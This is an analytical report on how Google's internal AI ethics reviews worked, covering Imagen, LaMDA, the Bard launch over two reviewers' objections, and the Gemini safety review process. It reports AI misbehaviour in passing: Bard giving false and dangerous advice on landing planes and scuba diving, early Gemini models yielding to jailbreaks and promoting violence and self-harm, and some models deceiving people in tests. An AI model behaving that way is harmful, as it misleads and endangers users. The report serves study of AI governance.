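Imagen makes pictures from written descriptions. AI Principles reviewers recognised that people could use it to make deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' image generators had no such ban.

Researchers then looked for a safe way to relax the ban. They generated 20,000 images of human faces and checked whether Google's existing face-detection software could pick out the photorealistic ones, which might resemble a real person. Google reported that the software worked well on generated images. The researchers replaced the ban with a filter that let testers make pictures of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared.

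Google gave no error rate for the filter. Even if it caught all 20,000 faces, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,700, at 95% confidence. That might be fine for a test among employees, but if the public tried to make a million realistic faces a day, the filter could let through up to 150 of them.

The filter also did not address stereotypes, since a cartoon of a doctor can be as stereotyped as a photograph. In Google's small internal assessments, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of objects and events also showed cultural biases, and raters liked its images less when they included people. Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

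It's unclear whether the reviewers blocked Imagen's launch or the researchers held it back themselves. Google called it only "our decision", and the one result it specifically credited to the AI Principles review was an aim to work on these problems in future research.

### How representative are the published cases?

Google chose which case studies to publish and never gave a refusal rate. It came closest in December 2018, when it described its first hundred or so reviews. Most projects had aligned with the Principles, some had needed changes, and Google had held back a "small number" of product uses. Later reports mentioned "hundreds" of reviews without a similar breakdown.

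In January 2023 Marian Croak, who led the Responsible AI team, and Gennai wrote in *Responsible AI* (2023) that the latest annual report included case studies on "how we make tough decisions on what or what not to launch". Of the report's three detailed case studies, only the one on Imagen involved a refusal. The other two covered the translation dataset and a new scale for classifying skin tones, both of which Google shared publicly.

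A refusal rate would have been some evidence of the reviewers' influence, but not enough to judge it. A rate of 2%, for example, could mean that reviewers were weak, or that teams respected them enough to fix problems in advance and never submit hopeless ideas. The rate would also leave out projects whose teams skipped a voluntary review.

A more useful number would be how often executives launched products that reviewers wanted to block. Google's case studies include no such disputes, but a company has little reason to publicise them, so their absence from the reports is very weak evidence that none happened.

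I would therefore treat the cases as examples of what reviewers could achieve, and not as a sample of what they usually achieved.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the review of research papers

Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics in these years was about a research paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, co-led the Ethical AI team, a research group with no power over launches. Google reviewed research papers separately from its AI Principles reviews, and in late 2020 executives demanded that Gebru either retract the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

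*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that Gebru said Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The company also argued that the research was not rigorous enough. In January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, out of its network, and later dismissed her. In February it put Croak in charge of Gebru's former team and several other groups working on fairness.

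Google responded publicly in its 2021 report, writing that after "a prominent researcher left", it had made its review of research more consistent and transparent and had appointed personnel specialists to examine sensitive departures. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, a researcher who left the Ethical AI team that year, called the review of papers "arbitrary" because the outcome depended so much on the reviewer. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process, although it had already announced changes in its report.

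Neither Gebru nor Mitchell ran AI Principles reviews, so their departures are not direct evidence about who could stop a product. But Google's managers had used a review to stop criticism of a technology the company was developing. Reviewers elsewhere in Google could reasonably have worried that objecting too strongly to an important product would put their own jobs at risk. This is a guess, and no published case shows a reviewer backing down for this reason.

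Other employees complained that ethics staff had no authority over product teams. Lemoine, who still worked in the Responsible AI team when he spoke to Tech Brew, said that groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube were not required to get ethics reviews from his team. He said his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product, and teams that weren't persuaded went ahead without them. Dylan Baker, a former engineer on the Ethical AI team, said that teams had little incentive to change their work for ethical reasons.

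Croak replied that Google was increasing its investment in responsible AI. Tulsee Doshi, the team's head of product, said that bringing the research groups together gave them a clearer mission and better contact with the rest of the company. These may be real improvements, but they don't address Lemoine's point, because a larger, better-connected team still can't make anyone accept a review.

The complaints deserve slightly less weight because Hanna and Baker had both joined a research institute that Gebru founded, and all three speakers came from the Responsible AI team, not the team that ran AI Principles reviews. Lemoine also thought that Google was "heading in the right direction" and said that some teams, including YouTube, did seek out reviews. However, his account fits what employees told Bloomberg in 2023 about the AI Principles reviews themselves, which were also mostly voluntary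 for consumer products.

### Did caution cost Google its lead in chatbots?

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made the opposite complaint in December 2025, saying that Google had "messed up" by investing too little in the technology behind chatbots and by being "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say "dumb things" (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he became head of AI at Microsoft, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in an interview (ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*).

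If the ethics reviews caused this delay, the reviewers had real power, but Google's executives had other reasons to hesitate. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. Nemade later told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Tay and the fear of bad publicity were the main obstacles to releasing LaMDA. Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal, in the article that Fox Business carried, that executives also worried about harm to search advertising, which brought in most of the company's revenue. Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft had less to lose and more to gain because it could add a chatbot to the workplace software it sold, while the benefits for Google were less clear. The reviewers also can't be responsible for the underinvestment that Brin described, since they did not set the research budget.

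Executives probably wanted to refuse to launch LaMDA anyway and gave the AI Principles as the official reason. This would explain how some employees could see the ethics staff as weak while others saw the company as too cautious. A reviewer's objection has an effect when executives share it, but we can't tell from this case what would have happened if they had wanted to launch.

The caution was not obviously a mistake either. Google's spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Microsoft had to limit its new Bing chatbot in February 2023 after it gave users inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers. But by keeping LaMDA almost entirely inside the company, Google learned less from ordinary users than OpenAI did, and it lost two of the researchers who had built the model. Nemade believes Google would have kept the technology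 to itself for longer if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

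## The Bard release and the overruled risk evaluation, 2022 to 2023

In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking Bard, the chatbot that Google had built to compete with ChatGPT. Google opened it to the public the same month. Journalists uncovered the dispute in 2023. Google's case studies leave out disputes of this kind.

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

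In early November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible "at this stage" for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later.

In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Digital ads brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and one executive described Google's response as make or break for its future.

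It's unclear who declared the code red. The New York Times named Pichai, who denied it in March 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, he said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, but confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly.

Google moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help build AI prototypes and products before its conference in May, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Some staff who would normally have overseen the safety of a chatbot may therefore have helped build one. Executives also discussed limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning those users that the technology could produce false or offensive statements.

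The chatbot team reportedly had 100 days to produce a competitor to ChatGPT. Quartz quoted Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, as saying that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT.

### "Let's get in line"

After ChatGPT appeared, Kent Walker told research and safety executives on the ATRC that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The Times reviewed a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff. In her retelling, Walker called AI "the company priority", asked the executives for their concerns, and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, and some answered that they would maintain safety standards.

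The ATRC was the body that could stop a language model from launching, and Walker had now told its members which answer the chief executive wanted. They could still raise concerns, but a concern raised by reviewers who know the preferred answer is more likely to lead to an extra filter or a disclaimer than to a refusal.

At a meeting with her team in December, Gennai suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. She said child safety still required 100%, but fairness might not need 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg reported her remarks in an article carried by Insurance Journal, but didn't explain what the scores measured. If they were the share of tests a product passed, a product scoring 80% to 85% would have failed 15 to 20 times as many tests as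 one scoring 99%.

Gennai's position had some merit. Google had admitted that it didn't fully know how to define fairness for AI systems, so a 99% threshold may have been more precise than the concept behind it. But her reason for lowering it was speed, and she did not claim that researchers had learned anything new about how much unfairness people could tolerate.

### Green Lane and the "recalibrated" risk

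Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, returned in December 2022 to review the company's AI strategy and approve plans for chatbot features in search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

A slide presentation that the newspaper obtained also described changes to product reviews. Google had set up a fast-track process called "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve upcoming AI more quickly. The company would also find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

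A quicker review can be just as strict if there are more reviewers, but Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs that January, including at least three on the responsible AI team, one of them its head of governance and programs. Self-review is a larger change, because a team must look for reasons to delay a product it has spent months building. Under the old system, the central team could review a product without that stake in it.

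Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was a competitor whose company's launch had started the rush, but the word is hard to read any other way. No published account establishes whether Bard itself went through the Green Lane.

### The announcement and the employees' warnings

Pichai announced Bard in February 2023 in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. He opened Bard to "trusted testers", promised that its answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information", and said that Google would make it more widely available "in the coming weeks".

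That last promise weakened the reviewers' position. When they submitted their evaluation in March, Google had already told the public and its investors that the product was coming. If the executives had agreed with the reviewers, the company would have had to retreat publicly from its answer to ChatGPT.

In a demonstration at its announcement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's shares fell by 7%, or about $100 billion in market value, according to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had sped up its project timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

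Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each helping improve Bard's conversation, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Many didn't like what they found, and in February one wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

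Shortly before the launch, another employee called Bard "a pathological liar". One reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These are anecdotes from people whom Google had asked to look for faults. Bloomberg, which saw screenshots of the discussion, didn't establish how often ordinary questions led to dangerous answers or whether Google fixed these problems before the launch. Still, the testers got the dangerous answers by asking Bard how to do something, without an elaborate attack.

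In early March the head of Bard reassured staff that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). People expect a search engine to lead them to facts, whereas they may forgive a brainstorming partner for a bad idea. But users could still ask Bard factual questions, and Google suggested in its launch post that they ask it to explain quantum physics.

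According to Bloomberg, managers told the staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them. Ethics employees said speaking up had become futile. Others at Google thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

### Four accounts of the March evaluation

Gennai's team had already documented that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online. In March, two of its members submitted a risk evaluation of Bard itself.

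In April 2023, The New York Times and Bloomberg described what happened to that document, and Gennai replied to each. A former employee gave a third version in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* in 2024, after Gennai had stopped leading the team.

| | The New York Times | Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Fox Business | Gennai's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
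| Source | Two people familiar with the process | People familiar with the matter | One anonymous former employee | Gennai, on the record |
| The reviewers' conclusion | Google should block the release | Bard was not ready and could cause harm | Bard was unsafe and Google should not turn it on | Reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed |
| What Gennai did | Removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | Overruled the evaluation | Edited the reviewers' responses and sent the product up to leadership | Corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks and escalated the analysis |
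| Who approved the launch | Not specified | Gives Gennai's reply | Leadership | Senior leaders in product, research and business |

Nobody disputes that reviewers assessed Bard before its release or that Gennai changed their work. In the replies that the two news organisations published, she also didn't deny that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release or that she had removed the recommendation. She told The New York Times that the reviewers should not have made a recommendation because Bard was an experiment, which comes close to confirming the central claim.

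The main dispute is over whether Gennai made Bard's risks look milder, as the newspaper's sources said. She said that she "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Both accounts could be true, because an editor can add risks to a list and also lower the severity rating of the worst one. Google could settle the question by publishing both versions of the evaluation, but it has not.

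The number of accounts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers for its whole article on ethics at Google, and only some of them can have known about the evaluation. The same few people may have talked to both news organisations, and the former employee in Fox Business may have been one of them or may have read the earlier articles. The evidence for a recommendation to block Bard is strong mainly because Gennai's own reply is consistent with it.

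Several other claims rest on the former employee alone:

- Some staff wanted to examine Bard's training data and its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words, because early results were "concerning". The answer was no, because Google was losing to ChatGPT.
- The risk assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt Google's business.
- Reviewers could ask product teams to run tests, but the teams could refuse.
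- Google allocated reviews through an online form nicknamed "CHAOS", which had no automatic alerts, and a request could sit untouched while the reviewer was away.
- Many of the people who completed reviews had no technical background.

A Google spokesperson dismissed these as "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and said they misrepresented how Google launches AI products. Some other evidence supports the claim about business risk, since Google based its 2022 risk framework partly on methods from its company-wide risk management. But Google wrote in that year's report that reviews prioritized AI's effects on people and their surroundings, so the former employee was at least describing a change that Google had not announced.

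The complaint about technical background also supports Gennai. If the people assessing Bard didn't understand how it worked, she may well have found inaccurate assumptions to correct. But that doesn't explain why she would also remove their conclusion, since she could have sent it on with a note saying she disagreed.

### Who took the final decision

Gennai said that the decision to launch wasn't solely hers, although Bloomberg's word "overruled" suggests that she approved it herself. She said she had escalated the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". Nobody has contradicted this, and the former employee also described the product going to leadership.

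The group was very probably the ATRC. Gennai described its members as leaders in product, research and business, which is how Google had described the council in 2021. The council also existed to decide cases like this one, which involved a large language model. But Gennai didn't name the council, and Google could have assembled a similar group for this decision.

Executives approved Bard, and Gennai decided what they would read beforehand. Neither her statement nor the news reports establish whether the executives had heard, from her or anyone else, that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. If they had, they weighed the objection and rejected it, as the system allowed. If they had not, a manager between them and the reviewers settled the most important question before it reached the people with authority to answer it.

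Gennai had little reason to resist the pressure to hurry. Walker had told the council to get in line, and according to Fox Business, the compliance and trust-and-safety teams that absorbed her group reported to him. If so, she led the reviewers while working under the executive who was applying that pressure. The two reviewers were in a worse position because Google had described no way for them to appeal a decision by their own manager.

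Pichai could have stopped the launch too. There is no account of him personally approving Bard, but he had announced it and was pressing for its release.

### Was the 2021 rule on language models met?

The ATRC had ruled in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, so the rule applied, and Google seems to have followed it, at least formally. Specialists from the central team assessed the product, their manager escalated the case, and senior executives decided. The former employee also called the process an AI Principles review, though they criticised everything else about it.

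Whether this was a "full" review is more doubtful. Under Google's published process, reviewers could decide whether an application went ahead. By Gennai's own account, the Bard reviewers were not supposed to give a view on this. She reduced their role from deciding, or at least recommending, to listing risks.

Google could answer that a council decision was its highest form of review, so nobody skipped a step, and that the Bard team could build on the eleven reviews LaMDA had already been through by the end of 2022. The second answer is weaker because those reviews included at least one for AI Test Kitchen, where LaMDA's only open-ended conversation was about dogs. An executive could learn very little from that approval about a chatbot that would discuss scuba diving.

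Google appears to have formally complied with the rule but largely missed its purpose. The rule was easy to satisfy because it allowed Google to launch a model that its reviewers thought unsafe.

Google did more reviews after releasing Bard. In its 2023 update, it reported more than 500 that year, over twice as many as in 2022, and said that it reviewed all generative AI projects. This partly closed the gap that voluntary reviews had left in the coverage of consumer products. It didn't restore the recommendation that Gennai had removed, and Google again didn't publish the number of refusals.

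### What the word "experiment" did

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders believed the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. This judgment about publicity may have been correct, since people expect less of a prototype.

The label also changed the review inside Google. Gennai used it to explain why the reviewers should not have said whether to proceed. Fox Business reports that she similarly argued that Bard was a preview product and that demonstrations did not typically go through the usual review steps. The former employee rejected this with an obscenity.

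Google's earlier conduct doesn't support the argument very well. The 2021 rule made no exception for experiments, and AI Test Kitchen, an experiment with far tighter limits than Bard, had needed multiple reviews. Seven months after that app's cautious rollout, Google was treating Bard's experimental status as a reason for reviewers to hold back.

An experiment can justify a lower standard if it is small, its participants know the risks, and someone has decided in advance which results would end it. Bard's users knew the risks reasonably well, and the experiment was small for a while. But Google had announced only that it would expand Bard to more countries and languages, not which results would make it withdraw the product, so the launch looked more like the first stage of a rollout than a test that Bard could fail.

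Any team can also call its launch an experiment. If doing so lowers the standard, product managers have a reason to use the label, and it will best fit the riskiest products because their behaviour is hardest to predict.

### Google's defence

Google released Bard on 21 March 2023, only in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Google Invites Public To Test Drive Its AI Chatbot Bard* (Mello, 2023) reports that users had to join a waiting list. The company told The New York Times that it had chosen a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the objections had some effect. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the reviewers asked for a block, but the release went ahead with conditions.

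*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described the safeguards at launch. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button let users check what they had read. A pop-up window warned that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right. The post included one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

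The waiting list reduced the number of people exposed, and so the frequency of harm. The cap probably helped with conversations that turn strange as they go on. Neither would do much for someone who asks a single question about diving and gets a dangerous answer. The warning and the button could protect that person, but only if they doubted an answer that sounded confident. Hsiao and Collins acknowledged that language models present false information confidently.

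As another example of caution, Pichai said Google had deliberately not yet connected Bard to its most capable models, according to Search Engine Journal. In February, however, he had said Google was using the small version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power, which let Google offer it to more users. Both reasons may be sincere, but the February one was an argument for a wider release.

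Google's best argument, which it didn't make in these statements, is that blocking Bard would not have kept people away from unreliable chatbots. By March 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users and Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing, so launching Bard added less harm than a review of Bard in isolation would suggest. Under the 2022 framework, reviewers were supposed to count the harm of not launching, and if Bard was safer than its rivals, as some employees believed, every user who switched to it was slightly better off.

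One weakness of the argument is that many people already relied on Google for facts, and some of them would have believed Bard when they would have doubted a start-up's chatbot. The argument would also excuse almost any launch by a company that is behind a rival. Microsoft was reasoning similarly. One of its executives wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later.

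### What happened after the launch

As Bard opened, Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). In one early response that was merely embarrassing, Bard called Google a monopoly and asked the government to break it up. In April, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that false but plausible answers were still common and "expected", and that nobody in the field had solved the problem (Fortune, 2023).

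The reviewers believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. They were right about the inaccuracy, which the chief executive acknowledged on television within a month. The danger is harder to judge. None of the three news accounts of the evaluation identifies anyone who was hurt after following Bard's advice, but two of them appeared within weeks of the launch. Injuries of this kind are also difficult to trace, because someone who is hurt, such as a diver who surfaces too fast, may never mention where the advice came from.

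An early record without serious injuries would not have proved the reviewers wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury. There is a 90% chance that nobody is hurt in the first million conversations, but Google should expect about 100 injuries in a billion. A limited release reveals common faults, such as wrong plant names, but often misses the rare disasters that most worried the employees who asked about planes and diving.

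At least one of the team's older worries led to a change. Google says that in 2023 it tested Bard for situations in which people might mistake it for a human, then limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns for itself and its claims to be human. These limits relate to the risk of emotional attachment, which Gennai's team had documented before the launch.

Pichai and the reviewers both expected Bard to give people false information, but they disagreed about whether Google should release it anyway. Gennai removed the reviewers' position on the release from the document.

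## The Responsibility and Safety Council and the first Gemini models, 2023

In April 2023, a month after it released Bard, Google merged Brain, a team in Google Research, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, took over the work on Google's strongest AI models. It built the Gemini models, and its own Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviewed them. Google's central reviewers still assessed the products that used the models, so two groups now shared the job that the Responsible Innovation team had done for Bard.

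### The merger

In 2023, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with its Brain research group, the day after Bloomberg published employees' complaints about the rush to release AI. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would run the combined unit. He and Pichai, in *Google DeepMind*, promised to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The unit's first big joint project would be a series of models that could handle text, images and other media, which became Gemini.

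In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He also announced a Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee research. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis said who would review the new models for safety.

DeepMind's existing reviewers took on the job, though they were used to a different kind of work. According to Alba and Love, people at Google had typically seen DeepMind as a place for research that might have no direct use in products. Now DeepMind was building the model behind Google's main chatbot. The Responsible AI team stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika, so for the next year many of Google's fairness researchers worked in a different division from Gemini's developers.

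### From a nameless group to a council

DeepMind had earlier negotiated for much stronger oversight. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement gave a board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, that DeepMind might create. No published account connects this board to the later council.

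The council began as a group of leaders who discussed the risks of DeepMind's research. Lila Ibrahim, who joined the laboratory as chief operating officer in 2018, made formalising the group one of her first projects. Ibrahim (2022) recalled in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that she gave it no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted people to talk candidly.

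By September 2022, DeepMind's internal review committee was called the Institutional Review Committee and met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described its members as rotating experts, including ethicists, engineers and security and policy staff. They could suggest which research "to change or slow". In June 2023, two months after the merger, TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* still referred to an internal review committee.

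The new name, Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), appeared by October 2023 in Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a letter to the British government. Google DeepMind wrote that the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years. That can only be true if the figure includes the earlier group's meetings, so the RSC is almost certainly the old committee renamed.

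In the public descriptions, rotating "senior leaders" chosen to represent different teams and functions had replaced the old committee's rotating experts, and the standard had changed. The old committee worked from DeepMind's own Operating Principles, whereas the RSC was to help uphold Google's AI Principles, which Google could rewrite without asking the lab.

### What the council could decide

A separate group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team, prepared cases for the council. If this team thought a model might pose risks, it worked with the developers on a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment. The assessment described the model's risks and benefits, how they might come about and what safeguards the developers planned. The team updated it as the model developed. For leading models, the council also saw safety test results.

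The council then recommended whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and on what conditions. In the terms used for Google's other reviewers, even a recommendation to block a release counts as advice. Google DeepMind did not tell the British government who received the recommendations or whether anyone had to follow them.

Other descriptions of the council are similar. Ibrahim wrote in 2022 that the group "advises". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a later model, describes the council as giving feedback during development and says that it "informs release decisions". On its *Responsibility & Safety* web page, Google DeepMind describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. As described, the council has less authority than Google gave its AI Principles reviewers, who could decide not to pursue an application.

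The council may still have had more influence than two specialists, who would need an executive's agreement to block a chatbot. Its members were themselves senior leaders and presumably ran some of the teams that would have to carry out its advice. If they agreed that a model needed another month of testing, they could probably arrange it. The council's weak formal powers would matter most if Hassabis or Pichai disagreed with it.

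It's also unclear who the council answered to. Hassabis presumably accepted or rejected its advice during development, since he ran the laboratory. A launch in a Google product also involved executives outside the laboratory, and Pichai was above all of them.

### Four councils

Google DeepMind has a second council, for AGI safety, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. It focuses on extreme risks from powerful systems that may exist in the future, and it works closely with the RSC. The laboratory's web page lists no role for it in approving current products. The RSC would handle a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, while Legg's council would handle a future system that might escape human control. The boundary is less clear for a current model that shows early signs of a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking.

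Google also had councils for the whole company. Fudzilla (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that DeepMind had failed to win more autonomy. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and applications. The Verge identified this board as the ATRC, which Ibrahim was due to join.

When Gemini arrived, the ATRC already had authority over DeepMind's work, and Ibrahim could have taken a dispute from one council to the other. No public document shows that she did, or that the ATRC reviewed Gemini. If it did, another member, Jeff Dean, may have had a conflict of interest. He sat on the ATRC in late 2022 and, after the merger, became the technical leader of Google's most important AI projects, starting with the models that became Gemini.

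In its October 2023 letter, Google DeepMind mentioned another body, the Responsible AI Council, which Google had set up to assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. Google DeepMind didn't explain how this council related to the ATRC, and one may have replaced the other.

| Council | Where it sat | What it considered | Power, as Google described it |
|---|---|---|---|
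| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | The laboratory's models, research and collaborations | Recommend whether to proceed, and on what conditions |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Extreme risks from future AGI | Safeguard processes and research; no stated power over launches |
| ATRC | Google | Escalated and precedent-setting cases | Order changes or stop a project |
| Responsible AI Council | Google | New and high-risk issues with models | Assess them |

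### How Google DeepMind reviewed Gemini

Google introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023 in three sizes: Nano, Pro and Ultra. It immediately began putting Nano and Pro in products, including Pro in Bard. Ultra, the most capable model, went first to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts, and Google planned to release it more widely in early 2024.

The technical report *Gemini* (2023), which Google later revised to cover the chatbot Gemini Advanced, describes the safety process. It had five main parts:

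1. **Impact assessment.** The Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote down the likely benefits and harms of the models, and the RSC reviewed its work. The harms included offensive content, risks to children, surveillance, and effects on the economy and environment.
2. **Policies.** Google listed the kinds of content the models should not produce, such as hate speech and guidance on making weapons, and used these categories to measure "launch readiness".
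3. **Mitigations.** Developers filtered the training data. They then collected prompts covering about 20 types of harm and trained the models to answer them safely.
4. **Evaluations.** Several groups tested the models against the policies and for dangerous abilities.
5. **Release.** After the reviews, Google wrote an internal model card for each "approved" version.

The assurance evaluations were the tests most useful to the council. A group outside the model's development team ran them at key milestones. The developers did not get the test questions and received only general lessons from the results, because otherwise they could have trained the model to pass without making it much safer. The testers also left out the filters that protect users of a finished product, so they measured something close to the model's inherent risk.

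Google published some unflattering results. The models still particularly needed improvement on medical advice and harassment. Early versions were vulnerable to simple "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and complied with requests to promote violence and self-harm. Safety training with text alone did not work when a harmful request also included a picture, so the developers built new training sets that combined text and pictures. The models were also worse at classifying photographs from poorer places and from regions outside North America and Europe.

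In the tests for dangerous abilities, Ultra solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. Some models deceived or influenced people in one-to-one conversations, though the overall results were mixed. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that would lead to catastrophic harm.

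### What Google left out

The report's chapter on responsible deployment names the RSC in only one sentence, about reviewing impact assessments. Google did not disclose what the council recommended, whether its members disagreed or who approved the models, although the word "approved" implies that somebody had the power to refuse.

Many of the safety results are also hard to judge. Google reported that policy violations had fallen over time, but not how often they still happened or how many it would accept. A fall from 10% of hostile prompts to 5%, for example, would be good progress, but the remaining rate might still justify delaying a release. Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether approval was an easy decision or the council rationalized a difficult one.

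Google DeepMind had told the British government that how well a model must perform to be "safe enough" is a normative question, and that the decision "needs to be taken in a legitimate way". Google did not publish the threshold it used for Gemini or name the person who chose it.

The external testing of Ultra probably came too late to influence the release of Pro, though it could still have influenced Ultra's. Independent groups tested Ultra over several weeks, designing their own tests and writing their own reports, but they received a version from December 2023, the month Gemini Pro went into Bard. The report describes the groups' methods and access in some detail but does not name the groups or give their findings.

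### One review for the model, another for the product

The RSC reviewed the models themselves. The "Google AI Principles team", presumably the Responsible Innovation team or its successor, separately assessed the risks of products such as Gemini Advanced before they launched. Most of the central reviews in 2023 were of this second kind and concerned the use of generative models in products, services and features.

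The published record is slightly better for the product reviews. Reviewers' conclusions about the version of Ultra that Google sold to developers led to extra safety tests on business data, safety filters on by default, and ways for customers to report bad outputs. Google also wrote that it released generative AI to the public only after teams had put in place the mitigations that reviewers recommended or required. If that is accurate, product reviewers could at least delay a launch until a team made the changes, though not necessarily stop it.

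Dividing the work makes sense because one model can end up in dozens of products, and repeating every test for each would be wasteful. A model reviewer also can't know in advance whether a product will be for schoolchildren or programmers. Two reviews should catch more faults than one, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each review catches nine out of ten serious faults, to use invented numbers. One fault in a hundred gets past both if the reviewers work independently, but one in ten does if the product reviewers don't recheck anything the council has passed.

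There were several places where a risk could slip between the two reviews:

- **The product may contain a different version of the model.** Google trained separate variants for its own apps and for outside developers. Many of the published model-level safety tests used the developers' variant. Bard used a version of Gemini Pro that Google had tuned specifically for it, so good results for one variant did not guarantee good results for the other.
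- **Each reviewer may leave a problem to the other.** The council could accept a weakness in medical advice because the product would have filters and warnings, while product reviewers could assume that the council had found the underlying weakness tolerable. In this case Google did test Gemini Advanced on medical advice, and told users in a privacy notice not to rely on it. But it did not disclose who judged the remaining risk acceptable.
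- **A product can combine systems.** Gemini could draw on Gmail, Google Maps and other services. A review of the language model alone would not catch a fault in the way a product connects it to another system, such as the image generator that embarrassed Google in February 2024.
- **Outside developers build their own products.** Google reviewed the service it sold them, but it could not run a full product review on every app they might make with it. For those apps, the model review mattered more.

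The report contains some evidence that the two groups shared information. Google wrote that it used model tests and product tests together to guide its safeguards and "inform deployment decisions". By that wording, the council only informed decisions about the model, and the AI Principles team only informed decisions about the product. Google did not identify who made either decision.

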